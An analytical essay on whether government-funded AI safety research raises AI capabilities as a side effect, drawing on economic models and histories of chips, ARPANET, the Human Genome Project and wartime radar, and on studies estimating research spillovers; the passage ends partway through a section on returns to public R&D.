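# Capability spillovers from mission-driven public research and what they mean for AI safety funding

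## Public missions, spillovers and the question for AI safety

Mission-driven research is research that a government or other funder pays for to reach a stated practical goal, such as a weapon, a Moon landing or a sequenced genome. Such programs have sometimes advanced technologies that they did not set out to develop, as when the Apollo program became a large early buyer of integrated circuits. Several governments now fund research to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. If a government spends billions on that goal, will it get safer AI or mostly more capable AI?

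The sums under discussion are large. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, argued that under most of the assumptions he tried, a country could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He gets there from ordinary cost-benefit figures. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than the country produces per head in a year. Jones then derives a rule for the share of income, s, that people should spend on lowering the risk:

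s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the size of the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η (an elasticity) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. With the cautious values η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of income. In his fuller simulations, the best amount to spend averages more than 8% of GDP. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that in about a third of the simulated scenarios the best amount was nothing, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

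The weak point in Jones's model is its assumption about η, the effectiveness of spending. He lets η vary widely, down to zero, but never below it, so more spending never raises the risk. If safety spending also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI is more dangerous, the added danger reduces the net benefit. If it cancels half the benefit, 1.8% becomes 0.9%. If it exceeds the benefit, each extra dollar raises the risk, and the best amount to spend on such a program is zero, however large the risk is.

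### Missions and other ways to pay for research

In *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality*, the economist Dominique Foray models missions on the work of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development in the Second World War and on the Apollo program. In both, a central agency made the decisions, coordinated the work and was the sole buyer, dealing with a few large suppliers. It recruited unusually large numbers of scientists and engineers, mostly to apply existing knowledge. Mission money also covers development, training and facilities, as well as research.

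University scientists choose their own research problems, and the state subsidizes them in return for teaching. Subsidies to firms, such as a tax credit for research spending, let the firm choose the topic because they are meant to increase innovation in general rather than produce a particular invention. These distinctions are less clear in practice. Funding agencies steer university research by directing grants to favored topics. Foray treats the COVID-19 vaccine effort as a looser kind of mission, with an urgent goal but little central control over the competing companies and universities that did the work.

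A mission succeeds if it hits its target. In Foray's account, everything else it produces is always a secondary objective, which managers may sacrifice to reach that target. He quotes Bloom and co-authors, who accepted that Apollo had wider benefits but thought the same resources could have produced more innovation if innovation had been the only aim. The people running a mission therefore have little reason to track its side effects, good or bad. In a rocket program, this means a missed opportunity at worst, but an untracked side effect of an AI safety program could determine whether the program was a good idea.

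### Why spillovers usually count as a benefit, and when they do not

A spillover is an effect of research on people or fields other than those the funder meant to support. Economists usually welcome spillovers because knowledge does not run out when more people use it. But discoverers can rarely charge everyone who benefits from their work, so private firms do less research than would be good for society, which is a standard argument for public funding.

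The benefits also look large. Matt Clancy (2023) estimated in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that a dollar spent on average science has roughly 70 times the social return of a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, counting long-run effects on income and health.

Most of his report, though, deals with a hypothetical case in which faster science does harm. A philanthropist's grants make scientific institutions work better, and people become healthier and richer. But the grants also speed up a discovery that lets individuals engineer new viruses, so it arrives before anyone has built the defenses. The same discovery ten years later might have done much less damage.

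Clancy calculates that, as long as civilization survives, the 70-fold return on science outweighs the new dangers if they kill fewer than about 0.15% of people per year. The forecasts he trusts most are far below that. Once he includes a small chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes. By his estimate, subject experts in a large forecasting tournament put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than "superforecasters" did (generalists with a good record on short-term questions). On the experts' numbers, in one version of his model, anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. Clancy himself leans toward the superforecasters. In his model, then, the spillover can change from beneficial to harmful, but nearly all of that change comes from an unlikely and extreme outcome.

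Clancy modeled biology and left out AI, partly because large companies outside the academic system drive progress in AI, whereas advances in the life sciences still come mostly from universities. This difference matters for public AI programs because it affects their counterfactual share, the part of a result that would not have appeared at about the same time without the program. If a company would have found a training trick within a few months anyway, a public program that finds it first adds very little to AI capabilities. The same discount applies to safety results, though it may be smaller, because companies have weaker reasons to pay for them.

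### General-purpose technologies

How far a spillover spreads depends on the kind of technology. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995) described a class of inventions that many industries use, that keep improving for a long time, and that prompt further invention in the industries that use them. The electric motor is an example. It was used in factories, trains and kitchens, and it became smaller, cheaper and more efficient over decades. Once each machine had its own motor, factory owners no longer had to arrange their machines around one central steam-driven shaft and could lay out the whole building differently.

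AI fits this description well, which makes its spillovers hard to contain. Improving a special-purpose tool, such as a lens coating, mostly improves lenses, whereas making a general AI model more reliable at long tasks improves it for drug design, bookkeeping and breaking into computers, whatever the purpose of the grant.

### Capability, safety research and differential progress

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to make them harder to misuse, or to let people understand and test them well enough to trust them. Because safety research is defined by its purpose, the same project can also raise capability. A capability spillover is an increase in AI capability caused by work funded for another goal, such as safety.

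*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a reason for public funding. A company that makes its AI safer bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so companies are likely to do too little and wait for others to act. The paper also describes a "safety-capability paradox," in which some safety measures improve the underlying system and some require a highly capable system to use. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how that produces its behavior. Interpretability could help people oversee a model, but it could also help them build more powerful and riskier applications.

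They sort safety work by how closely it is tied to capability. They count incident-response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for spotting harmful content as separable, and reliability improvements and technical alignment research (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) as entangled. Evaluation falls into both groups, with "testing protocols and evaluation frameworks" in the separable one and evaluation that needs sophisticated AI reasoning in the entangled one. That split seems right, and it should make funders wary of approving or rejecting whole fields by name.

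Differential progress means that safety advances faster than capability because of a choice about what to fund or publish. A program that advances capability a little and safety a lot still counts, so some spillover does not by itself determine whether AI safety work should be funded. The two kinds of progress are hard to compare, however, because they have no common unit.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a commercially attractive technology, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive, and he wanted defenses to come before the weapons they defend against. Oddly, given the later debate, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because he thought people would have to face its dangers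 eventually and it would help with other risks. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* returned to the idea, with the timing of advanced AI as the main case. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, then turned it into advice for funders and regulators to consider a whole portfolio of technologies and advance the ones that reduce risk relative to the ones that raise it. They count safety, defensive and substitute technologies as risk-reducing.

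Anders Sandberg, one of those co-authors, gives examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power plant that causes the harm, while solar power is a substitute because it supplies the same electricity with less risk. Engineers developing encryption that quantum computers cannot break are trying to put a defense in place before the threat arrives. AI alignment seems to him a very clear application, because powerful AI without a method for making it safe would probably be disastrous. Yet he also says that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mix good and bad. AI is one of those technologies, so his two judgments seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the safety work acts directly on the AI system's behavior, since a funder can then judge the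 work without forecasting everything AI will do to the economy.

A more serious objection dates from 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann wrote, in an essay that Clancy quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He expected secrecy to last perhaps five years, and any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. Clancy accepts these time limits but argues that if AI is about to transform society, even a temporary lead of several years for safety could be very valuable.

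The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defensive technology alone, because the defenses would have to work well enough against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. It grants that defensive work might avert some risks. This objection is much stronger against treating differential progress as a complete plan than against using it to choose between two grants.

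### Two kinds of program, two routes to capability

Two kinds of public programs might produce capability spillovers. A safety mission aims to make AI safer. One example is *AI Forge*, a joint project of DARPA (the US defense research agency) and the National Science Foundation. A science mission uses AI as a tool for another purpose, such as developing new materials or medicines. The largest example is the Genesis Mission, which has more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

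In a program whose mission is AI safety, any gain in capability is a by-product, and the funder can weigh it against what the program did for safety. A program with a scientific mission aims from the start to build capable AI, at least for its scientific tasks. Whether the gain carries over to general models is a separate question. Unless somebody adds safety work to the program, the value of the science may be the only benefit to weigh against the risks of that gain.

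Research can raise AI capabilities directly when the result itself makes systems able to do more. For example, a team may publish a way to stop models from making errors in long chains of reasoning, which any developer could then use to build a model that reasons better. How much this matters depends on what the result is, who can use it, and how soon someone else would have found it. A funder can limit the effect somewhat by picking other topics or delaying publication.

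The indirect route can operate even when a result has no technical use for capability. Suppose researchers invent a test that reliably shows whether a model will follow its instructions but does nothing to improve the model. A hospital or ministry that had been holding back may now buy the system. Revenue rises, investors put in more money, and the developer spends some of it on chips and researchers for the next model. Economists say that public research money crowds in private spending when it causes firms to spend more on their own research, and crowds it out when it causes them to spend less. Buyers may also take more risks with a system once it seems safer, offsetting part of the safety gain, an effect known as risk compensation.

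Governments present the start of this chain as a benefit. DARPA's stated hypothesis for AI Forge is that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Similarly, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the October 2026 security package, which includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, is supposed to give investors confidence and help drive adoption. Officials offered these hopes while making the case for spending. They are good evidence that the indirect route is intended, but they don't show how large its effect is. Wider adoption also raises capability only if some of the resulting money goes into building better models.

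The indirect route is also much harder for a funder to block. Withholding a paper can keep a useful trick from developers, but a safety method makes few systems safer if nobody hears about it. The better the method works, the more reason people have to deploy the systems it covers. Some of that extra deployment will replace less safe AI, and some will happen where people had been right to wait.

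## How goal-directed programs produced technology nobody planned

A mission-driven program can advance a technology it did not set out to develop in at least four ways. It can buy a new product early and in bulk, build infrastructure that others later join, create tools and data that others reuse, or train people who go on to work elsewhere. Economists disagree about how much credit such programs deserve for the technologies that follow. Vernon Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) argued that military research and purchasing had played an important part in six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. His critics replied that he had picked technologies in which he already knew the government had mattered. Judging between these views requires knowing whether anyone intended the wider use, and what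 other people would have built without the program.

### Early purchasing: integrated circuits

US military electronics often broke down in the early 1950s. A 1952 study found that vacuum-tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly, according to *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the chip industry (Slomovic 1988). Transistors were smaller and more reliable, but large systems needed many of them, and the connections between them often failed. An integrated circuit, or chip, avoids many of these failures by putting the transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon.

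The armed services paid for several attempts to shrink electronics, including $26 million for an Army program called Micromodule. None of them led to the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in 1958 without government money, although he knew the military was interested, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon worked out how to mass-produce chips. Private customers were skeptical, and IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using chips in its new 360 line of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the guidance computer of the Apollo spacecraft, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile.

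Slomovic gives these figures for US shipments of integrated circuits (the government shares before 1965 are estimates):

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

*Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) puts the government's share of chip purchases in 1965 at only 55%, so it is unclear how fast commercial buyers took over. Both estimates show the share falling to a little over a third by the end of the decade. The government bought more chips every year, but private purchases grew from nothing to almost $200 million in six years.

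The early orders helped to create that private market by lowering costs. Manufacturers got better at making chips as they made more of them, and Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of early semiconductor devices by 20–30%. If r is the cut per doubling and C₀ the starting cost, then the cost once cumulative output has grown n-fold is:

C = C₀ × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

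A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to somewhere between 3% and 11% of its starting level.

Actual prices fell quickly too. The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer paid Fairchild $43.50 each for 100 chips in February 1962, according to the electronics magazine EEJournal, and $29.10 each for 200 more in April. The drop probably reflects the larger order as well as learning. For late 1964, suppliers were quoting about $3 each for similar chips in orders of around 100,000.

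Minuteman may have mattered more to the early chip industry than Apollo, the more famous buyer. According to the Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20–30 each, or $4–6 million in total. That was a large sum when US companies shipped only $20 million of chips in 1962 and 1963 combined, but it was small compared with the $79 million they shipped in 1965. By then, Minuteman had become the largest single buyer.

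NASA and the Air Force wanted guidance computers and had no need for a civilian chip industry, but their suppliers had one in mind. Texas Instruments built a small computer as one of its first demonstrations of the new chips, and Mowery says the company saw the commercial potential from the start.

Slomovic sets out the argument that chips would have come without government spending, because telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed them, and that the spending brought the industry forward by a few years at most. She does not fully accept this, since military chips may themselves have prompted companies to look for civilian uses. The military mission also had some influence on the invention itself. Mowery compares the prospect of military orders to a prize, which led Texas Instruments to risk its own money. Still, two companies arrived at the integrated circuit within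 about a year of each other, which suggests that somebody would have found it soon. Government spending seems to have brought the industry forward by a few years, and the invention by less than that.

### Shared infrastructure: ARPANET

In the 1960s ARPA, as DARPA was then called, paid for expensive computers at universities and contractors across the United States. Researchers at one site could not easily use a computer at another, so ARPA decided to link the machines. At the start of 1969 it hired Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a small company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to build the equipment. By the end of that year the network, ARPANET, connected four sites.

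The network used packet switching, in which a computer breaks each message into small pieces, labels each piece with its destination and sends them separately. Machines along the way pass each piece on by whatever route is free, and the receiving computer puts the message back together. This lets many people share one line and lets traffic go around a broken link. Ruttan credits a public demonstration in October 1972 with persuading skeptics in the computer and telephone industries that the method could be commercially viable.

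Researchers with access to ARPANET soon used it mostly for email. In 1983 the network switched to TCP/IP, a common set of rules that lets separate networks exchange traffic, and the military moved its operational users to their own network. The National Science Foundation then built a national network for universities on the same rules, and private companies took over most of the system by the mid-1990s.

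Joseph Licklider, who had run ARPA's computing office, and Robert Taylor, who started the network project there, predicted in 1968 that people would soon communicate better through computers than face to face. They expected a medium for conversation, at least among people with shared interests, though nothing in ARPA's budget depended on it. Ruttan therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that neither the network's sponsors nor its designers expected personal and commercial email to become its main use. Online shops and banks were much further from anyone's plans.

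Ruttan also holds that no organization other than ARPA was ready to supply the money and expertise, and in his book he guesses that the internet would otherwise have come at least a decade later. The economist Jurgen Brauer disagrees in *Review article* (2007), arguing that scientists would have wanted to connect their computers anyway and that the government could have given the money to the National Science Foundation from the start. The second point only changes which public agency pays. Better evidence for his side comes from abroad. Donald Davies worked out packet switching independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in the mid-1960s, and the French government funded CYCLADES, a network whose ideas influenced TCP/IP.

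So packet-switched networks were coming anyway, but it is less clear that the world would have ended up with a single open one. National telephone companies were building their own packet networks in the 1970s, and they generally charged by use and controlled the networks centrally. Without ARPANET, email might have arrived at about the same time, but the web might have taken much longer because it depended on anyone being able to add to it without a telephone company's permission.

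### Tools and open data: the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA. This would have cost far too much with the methods of 1990, so its US planners also set a goal of cutting the cost of sequencing to 50 cents a letter within five years. The project paid for chromosome maps, software that pieces together overlapping fragments, and large numbers of automated sequencing machines. Part of its effect therefore came from buying equipment, as with chips.

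The Human Genome Project had unusual rules on data. In 1996 the leaders of the main sequencing centers met in Bermuda and agreed to publish every assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters within 24 hours. They did this for practical reasons, such as keeping centers from duplicating each other's work. As a result, researchers anywhere could look up part of a gene years before the project finished, without paying or signing anything.

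The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001, about $10 million in 2007 and little more than $1,000 by the mid-2010s. Most of the steep fall came after the Human Genome Project had ended. Companies such as 454 Life Sciences and Solexa released machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once, and a separate US government grant program, begun in 2004, funded work toward a $1,000 genome. Those machines were much more useful because the project had already produced a reference sequence. Assembling a genome from very short fragments is hard, but a computer can quite easily find where each fragment belongs in an already assembled genome.

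Doctors now use cheap sequencing to choose cancer drugs and screen pregnancies. Medical benefits were the stated reason for the Human Genome Project, so these uses were not entirely unplanned. Better examples of unplanned uses are tracking new virus variants in near real time and selling ancestry tests by post.

There is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the public program, because it had a private rival. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the human genome within three years, and both projects announced drafts in June 2000. By then the public project was probably speeding up the sequencing only slightly, although Celera had used the public data in its assembly and might have struggled without it.

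The open release mattered more. Celera restricted the use of its data on some genes for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced them too. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2013) compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of products such as genetic tests by about 20–30%. The comparison involves more or less the same company and scientific field on both sides, so this evidence is firmer than most of what historians can offer about chips or the internet.

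### Trained people: the Radiation Laboratory

In 1940 American scientists preparing for war wanted to find aircraft and ships through darkness and fog. Radar does this by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes, but existing sets could not produce enough power at short wavelengths. That autumn a British delegation brought over the cavity magnetron, which could, and the US government set up the Radiation Laboratory at MIT to build radar around it.

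*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) traces the laboratory's growth from perhaps 20 scientists to more than 4,000 staff. They included professors, students and recent graduates, many of them physicists. Staff tested radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings, went to factories to help with production, and visited bases and battlefronts to see how crews used the equipment. An offshoot at Harvard, which worked on jamming enemy radar, retrained biologists and chemists as radar technicians. By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar.

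When the war ended, these people went back to universities and companies knowing a great deal about microwave electronics. They also wrote up the laboratory's methods in 28 volumes that any engineer could buy. Frederick Terman, who had led the Harvard offshoot, returned to Stanford as dean of engineering. Gross and Sampat credit him with laying the foundation there for Silicon Valley's rise in electronics. Ten members of the MIT laboratory later won Nobel Prizes, according to the encyclopedia article *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, though that probably reflects whom the laboratory hired more than what it taught them. Gross and Sampat call the evidence about its effect on careers anecdotal, but their separate statistical work finds that wartime research had lasting effects on where and what Americans invented.

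One of the laboratory's outside contracts may have been as important as anything it built. Some radar receivers used semiconductors such as germanium, so the laboratory paid Karl Lark-Horovitz's group at Purdue University to study them, and the Army continued the funding after the war. According to Mowery, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built on this wartime work when its scientists invented the transistor in 1947. Bell Labs paid for the invention itself. Before the public announcement, William Shockley of Bell Labs nervously asked an Army official whether the Purdue group had already found the same effect. The official said no, though the group was probably only six months away from finding it.

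The transistor would have come six months later if Bell Labs had failed and Purdue had carried on with its military funding. But without the wartime research on germanium, both groups would have started from further back, and nobody knows how much longer they would have taken. A program's counterfactual contribution can look very small when the team that would otherwise have succeeded depended on the same program.

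Radar would have been developed without MIT. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) describes the United States as trailing both Britain and Germany in the field between the wars. The laboratory's trained staff are probably the most clearly unplanned result in any of these cases, because nobody set it up to supply peacetime industry with engineers. They are also the hardest result to quantify, because the same physicists would have done other work if there had been no war, and some of that work might have been better.

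### Ruttan's argument and the problem of picking winners

Ruttan argues that a radically new technology often needs decades of support before it becomes profitable, while private investors seldom wait even ten years. Much of the gain also goes to other companies. A military that badly wants the product has less reason to worry about either problem, and its orders bring the cost down for everyone. In the late 1940s, for instance, Boeing doubted that it could sell enough passenger jets to cover the cost of designing one. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved that problem and led to the Boeing 707.

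In a review that Mises Wire reprinted as *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Higgs objected that the six technologies are not a random sample and that Ruttan seems to have chosen them because he knew the government had played an especially large part. A funder can learn from Ruttan's histories that successful technologies often received military money, but also needs to know how often a mission leads to a successful technology. If the military contributed to all six successes but ran 60 programs of similar size, the rate would be one in ten, and a reader who knew only the six histories could not tell that from one in two.

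Brauer adds that Ruttan left out candidates with civilian roots, such as the shipping container, and seldom considered alternatives. He gives a good example of an alternative from the space race. An Army team put the first US satellite into orbit in January 1958 with a rocket derived from a missile. Six weeks later, the Vanguard rocket, which was derived from weather-research rockets, also put a satellite into orbit. The Navy ran Vanguard, so the example is better evidence that satellite launches didn't need missiles than that they didn't need government. Brauer also suggests that without the First World War people might now travel in airships, which is less convincing.

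Ruttan's numbers also need care, since he puts defense at almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960, while Slomovic puts the government at 48%. Higgs quotes him as conceding that rigorous statistical evidence on the economic effect of military research does not yet exist and perhaps cannot. He also concedes that the military programs carried very heavy opportunity costs, since the same engineers and money could have produced something else.

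The objection about selecting only successes is right, and it applies equally to chips, ARPANET, the Human Genome Project and radar. Such cases can show that a spillover channel exists and how it works, but estimating the odds that the next mission will use it requires looking at failures as well.

### Missions that left little behind

Concorde is the usual example. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together, and the development cost rose from an early estimate of around £150 million to more than £1 billion. The aircraft flew well, but only the two countries' national airlines ever operated it, with 14 planes between them, and it retired in 2003 without a successor. Its engineers did pioneer electronic flight controls and carbon brakes on an airliner, and some people think the experience of working together helped Airbus. Much of its other technology, such as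 a nose that drooped so the pilots could see the runway, solved problems that hardly any other aircraft had.

The US Department of Defense's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program (VHSIC) of the 1980s is a closer comparison, because it had the same kind of buyer and product as Minuteman. The department started it because military chips had fallen behind commercial ones by the 1970s. Mowery reports that its managers budgeted a little over $200 million for six years, spent nearly $900 million over ten, and failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing while the program was still running, thought that it had met its early technical goals and that the technology would spread whatever the Pentagon did. But she could find only one aircraft, the F-111D, that was getting the new chips.

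Secrecy was part of the trouble. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted both their use and the methods for making them. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out partly for that reason, and Intel, working on its own, went on to build a chip with more than a million transistors. But the main difference from the 1960s was probably that the government had become a much smaller customer. It had bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962 but was buying only 10% by 1978, and an industry with better customers elsewhere had little reason to follow its lead.

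Some missions spread a technology that people outside the mission might have been better off without. Ruttan traces the first US commercial nuclear plants to the Navy's 1950 decision to develop a light-water reactor for submarines. Utilities adopted this design, and experiments with others had ended by the mid-1960s. Ruttan still counts nuclear power among his six technologies, although safety, health and environmental concerns had stopped the industry's expansion by the end of the 1970s.

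### Program features that seem to raise spillover

The programs whose technology spread most widely paid for general components. A logic gate does the same job in a missile and in a cash register, and a packet network can carry any kind of data. Concorde's engineers, by contrast, worked mostly on parts for flying at twice the speed of sound. A funder can often tell in advance whether a program's components will be general, even without knowing who will eventually use them.

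Open results also helped, sometimes for reasons that had nothing to do with the mission. In 1951 Bell Labs held a symposium on the transistor for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. AT&T later licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone for a nominal fee, but Mowery attributes this to an antitrust settlement with the Justice Department. John von Neumann's 1945 report on how a computer could store its own program circulated so widely that Army lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable, which left any company free to use them. This kind of openness would spread dangerous capabilities just as well.

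Staff who move carry knowledge that never gets into a report. The Radiation Laboratory exchanged staff with manufacturers, and nearly everyone there dispersed at once when the war ended. Skills spread from private companies in the same way. Stanford sent a junior professor, James Gibbons, to Shockley's semiconductor company to learn to make silicon devices and bring the techniques back to the university. A permanent government laboratory whose scientists stay for their whole careers would presumably spread much less knowledge.

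Using many outside contractors puts the knowledge into organizations that have other customers. The wartime research office behind the Radiation Laboratory signed more than 2,500 contracts. According to Gross and Sampat, most companies got the first right to patent their inventions, while the government kept a free license for military use. The firms could therefore take the work into peacetime markets. But the number of contractors isn't the only thing that matters, since the office concentrated its radar money at MIT.

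Whether newcomers can enter the market may matter more. New companies won only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959, but they made 63% of the industry's sales. Mowery thinks purchasing shaped the industry at least as much as research funding did, because the US military would buy from firms it had never dealt with. European defense ministries mostly stayed with their established suppliers. The US military also required a second source for each chip, another company that could make an identical part if the first ran into trouble, so rival firms had to give each other their designs and enough of their production methods to make the copy work.

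## How large the spillovers are

Economists estimate the typical size of spillovers by comparing places, industries or years that got a lot of public research money with others that got less. But agencies tend to fund fields that already look promising. American electronics would have grown after 1945 even without the military, so simply comparing electronics with textiles would overstate the effect of public money. The main studies each handle this problem differently, and their estimates range from no detectable spillover to a return of about 200% a year.

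### Wartime research and local clusters

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of every contract signed by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the US wartime research office, and the resulting patents. At the height of the war, the US government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents. They divided the country into clusters, each one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where radar research was concentrated. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD funding, then compared how high-share and low-share clusters fared between 1930 and 1970.

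Before the war, the clusters that would later get more OSRD money were growing no faster than the others. Afterwards they pulled ahead, and the gap kept widening. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with about 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money.

OSRD closed soon after the war, but its effect kept growing for 25 years. Very little of that growth came from patents that built directly on OSRD inventions or from the later patents of OSRD's own contractors. The military kept funding research in many of the same places, but the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of this money. Most of the growth came from other companies: new firms, local firms entering a new field, and firms that moved their research in from elsewhere. Gross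 and Sampat conclude that the war brought together enough skilled people and firms in these places to attract more of them.

This happened only in counties that were already among the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. A government that put the same money into a county with little existing research should probably not expect the same result.

The main weakness of the comparison is that research can move. If a company moves a laboratory from an unfunded county to a funded one, the gap between the two grows by two laboratories, although the country has no more research than before. Clusters with little OSRD funding did lose ground after the war, so some research probably did move. Jobs can move too. Counties that did OSRD work in an electrical industry had about 90% more manufacturing jobs in that industry in 1980, but there are no pre-war job figures to show whether they already had more.

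A second comparison, between countries, addresses part of this problem. In the quarter of technical fields where OSRD had been most active, US patenting rose over 40% more after the war than British and French patenting, relative to fields where OSRD had not been active. Laboratories moving between US states could not produce that difference, but engineers switching from chemistry to electronics could. The evidence that wartime research changed what Americans invented is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them invent more in total.

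### Two answers about the space program

NASA chose contractors that were already good at what it needed, so they might have grown anyway. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) get around this problem by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which show what spaceflight requires but don't reflect where American companies were strong. They searched US patents from before 1958 for the technical terms in these reports to identify which industries in which counties had useful skills before the space race. The race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite.

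In their draft, Kantor and Whalley (2023) followed 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They compared the two main space industries (transportation equipment and electronics) with other industries, both in counties that had the early skills and in counties that did not.

The space industries in the skilled places grew by roughly 35–50% more than the rest in employment, capital and value added (the value of what a factory makes, minus the materials it buys). But they did not become noticeably more productive, and there was no measurable gain for other industries in the same county or for neighboring counties. Each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with the 0.6 to 0.8 that economists usually find for general government spending. If companies had needed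 time to learn how to use a new technology, the effects should have been much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, but they were not.

The 2023 draft put the multiplier at 1.6, five times the published figure, so the estimate is hard to treat as precise. The conclusion did not change, however, because in both versions NASA's contracts raised local output no more than ordinary government spending does.

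More importantly, a comparison between counties misses any benefit shared by the whole country. Suppose NASA's early orders made electronics cheaper, that this raised output by 2% in every county, and that the contracts raised it by another 1% in contractors' counties. The comparison would show only the 1%. In their draft, Kantor and Whalley also leave out services, foreign users and NASA's own laboratories, and describe their estimates of technological spillovers as probable lower bounds.

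Corrado, Grassi and colleagues (2023), in *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They built a mathematical model of the US economy with a space industry in it and fitted the model to quarterly figures from 1960 to 2018. In simplified form, the stock of technologies, Z, changes like this:

Z (now) = 0.98 × Z (last quarter) + constant × (space output)^μ

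About 2% of technologies become obsolete each quarter, and space activity adds new ones. The exponent μ is the size of this spillover. Its estimated value was highest in the 1970s, at 0.42, and lowest in the 2000s, at 0.15, so a 10% rise in space output would have produced about 4% more new technologies in the 1970s and 1.4% more in the 2000s. In simulations of an identical jump in space activity, GDP is 2.2% higher after 20 years with the 1970s value and 0.9% higher with the 2000s value. Over those 20 years, each dollar of space spending yields about $5 of GDP with the 1970s value and $3 with the 2000s value.

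These results depend heavily on the model, because there is no comparison group. Apart from space, the model's only source of long-run growth is an unexplained remainder, so it doesn't separately account for research by companies, universities or other agencies. If space output and productivity both grew quickly in the 1960s for unrelated reasons, the model could easily attribute the productivity growth to space. When Corrado and colleagues replaced space industry output with the combined budgets of NASA and the Defense Department, the estimated spillover rose and fell in a different pattern.

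The 2.2% comes from a simulated increase, so it is not an estimate of what Apollo added, although *Space exploration and economic growth* (Corrado, Cropper and Rao, 2023) describes it as the effect that space activity had in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper does say it is unclear whether new space spending could repeat the early effects. A follow-up, *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier* (Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo), addresses the biggest gap in the model by adding a separate research sector and using patent citations to trace the links between space and other technologies. So far, Kantor and Whalley's evidence on how NASA affected the places where it spent money is much more convincing, and the national effect remains uncertain.

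### The return on a dollar of public research

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, revised in December 2025, use decisions in Congress to study the whole country. They searched budget documents, committee reports and newspapers for the reasons behind 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded the 46 changes that Congress had made because of the state of the economy, such as the stimulus money of 2009, and kept the rest, which had other causes, such as Sputnik or President Nixon's "war on cancer." They then compared productivity over the 15 years after each kind of change with a forecast based on earlier data.

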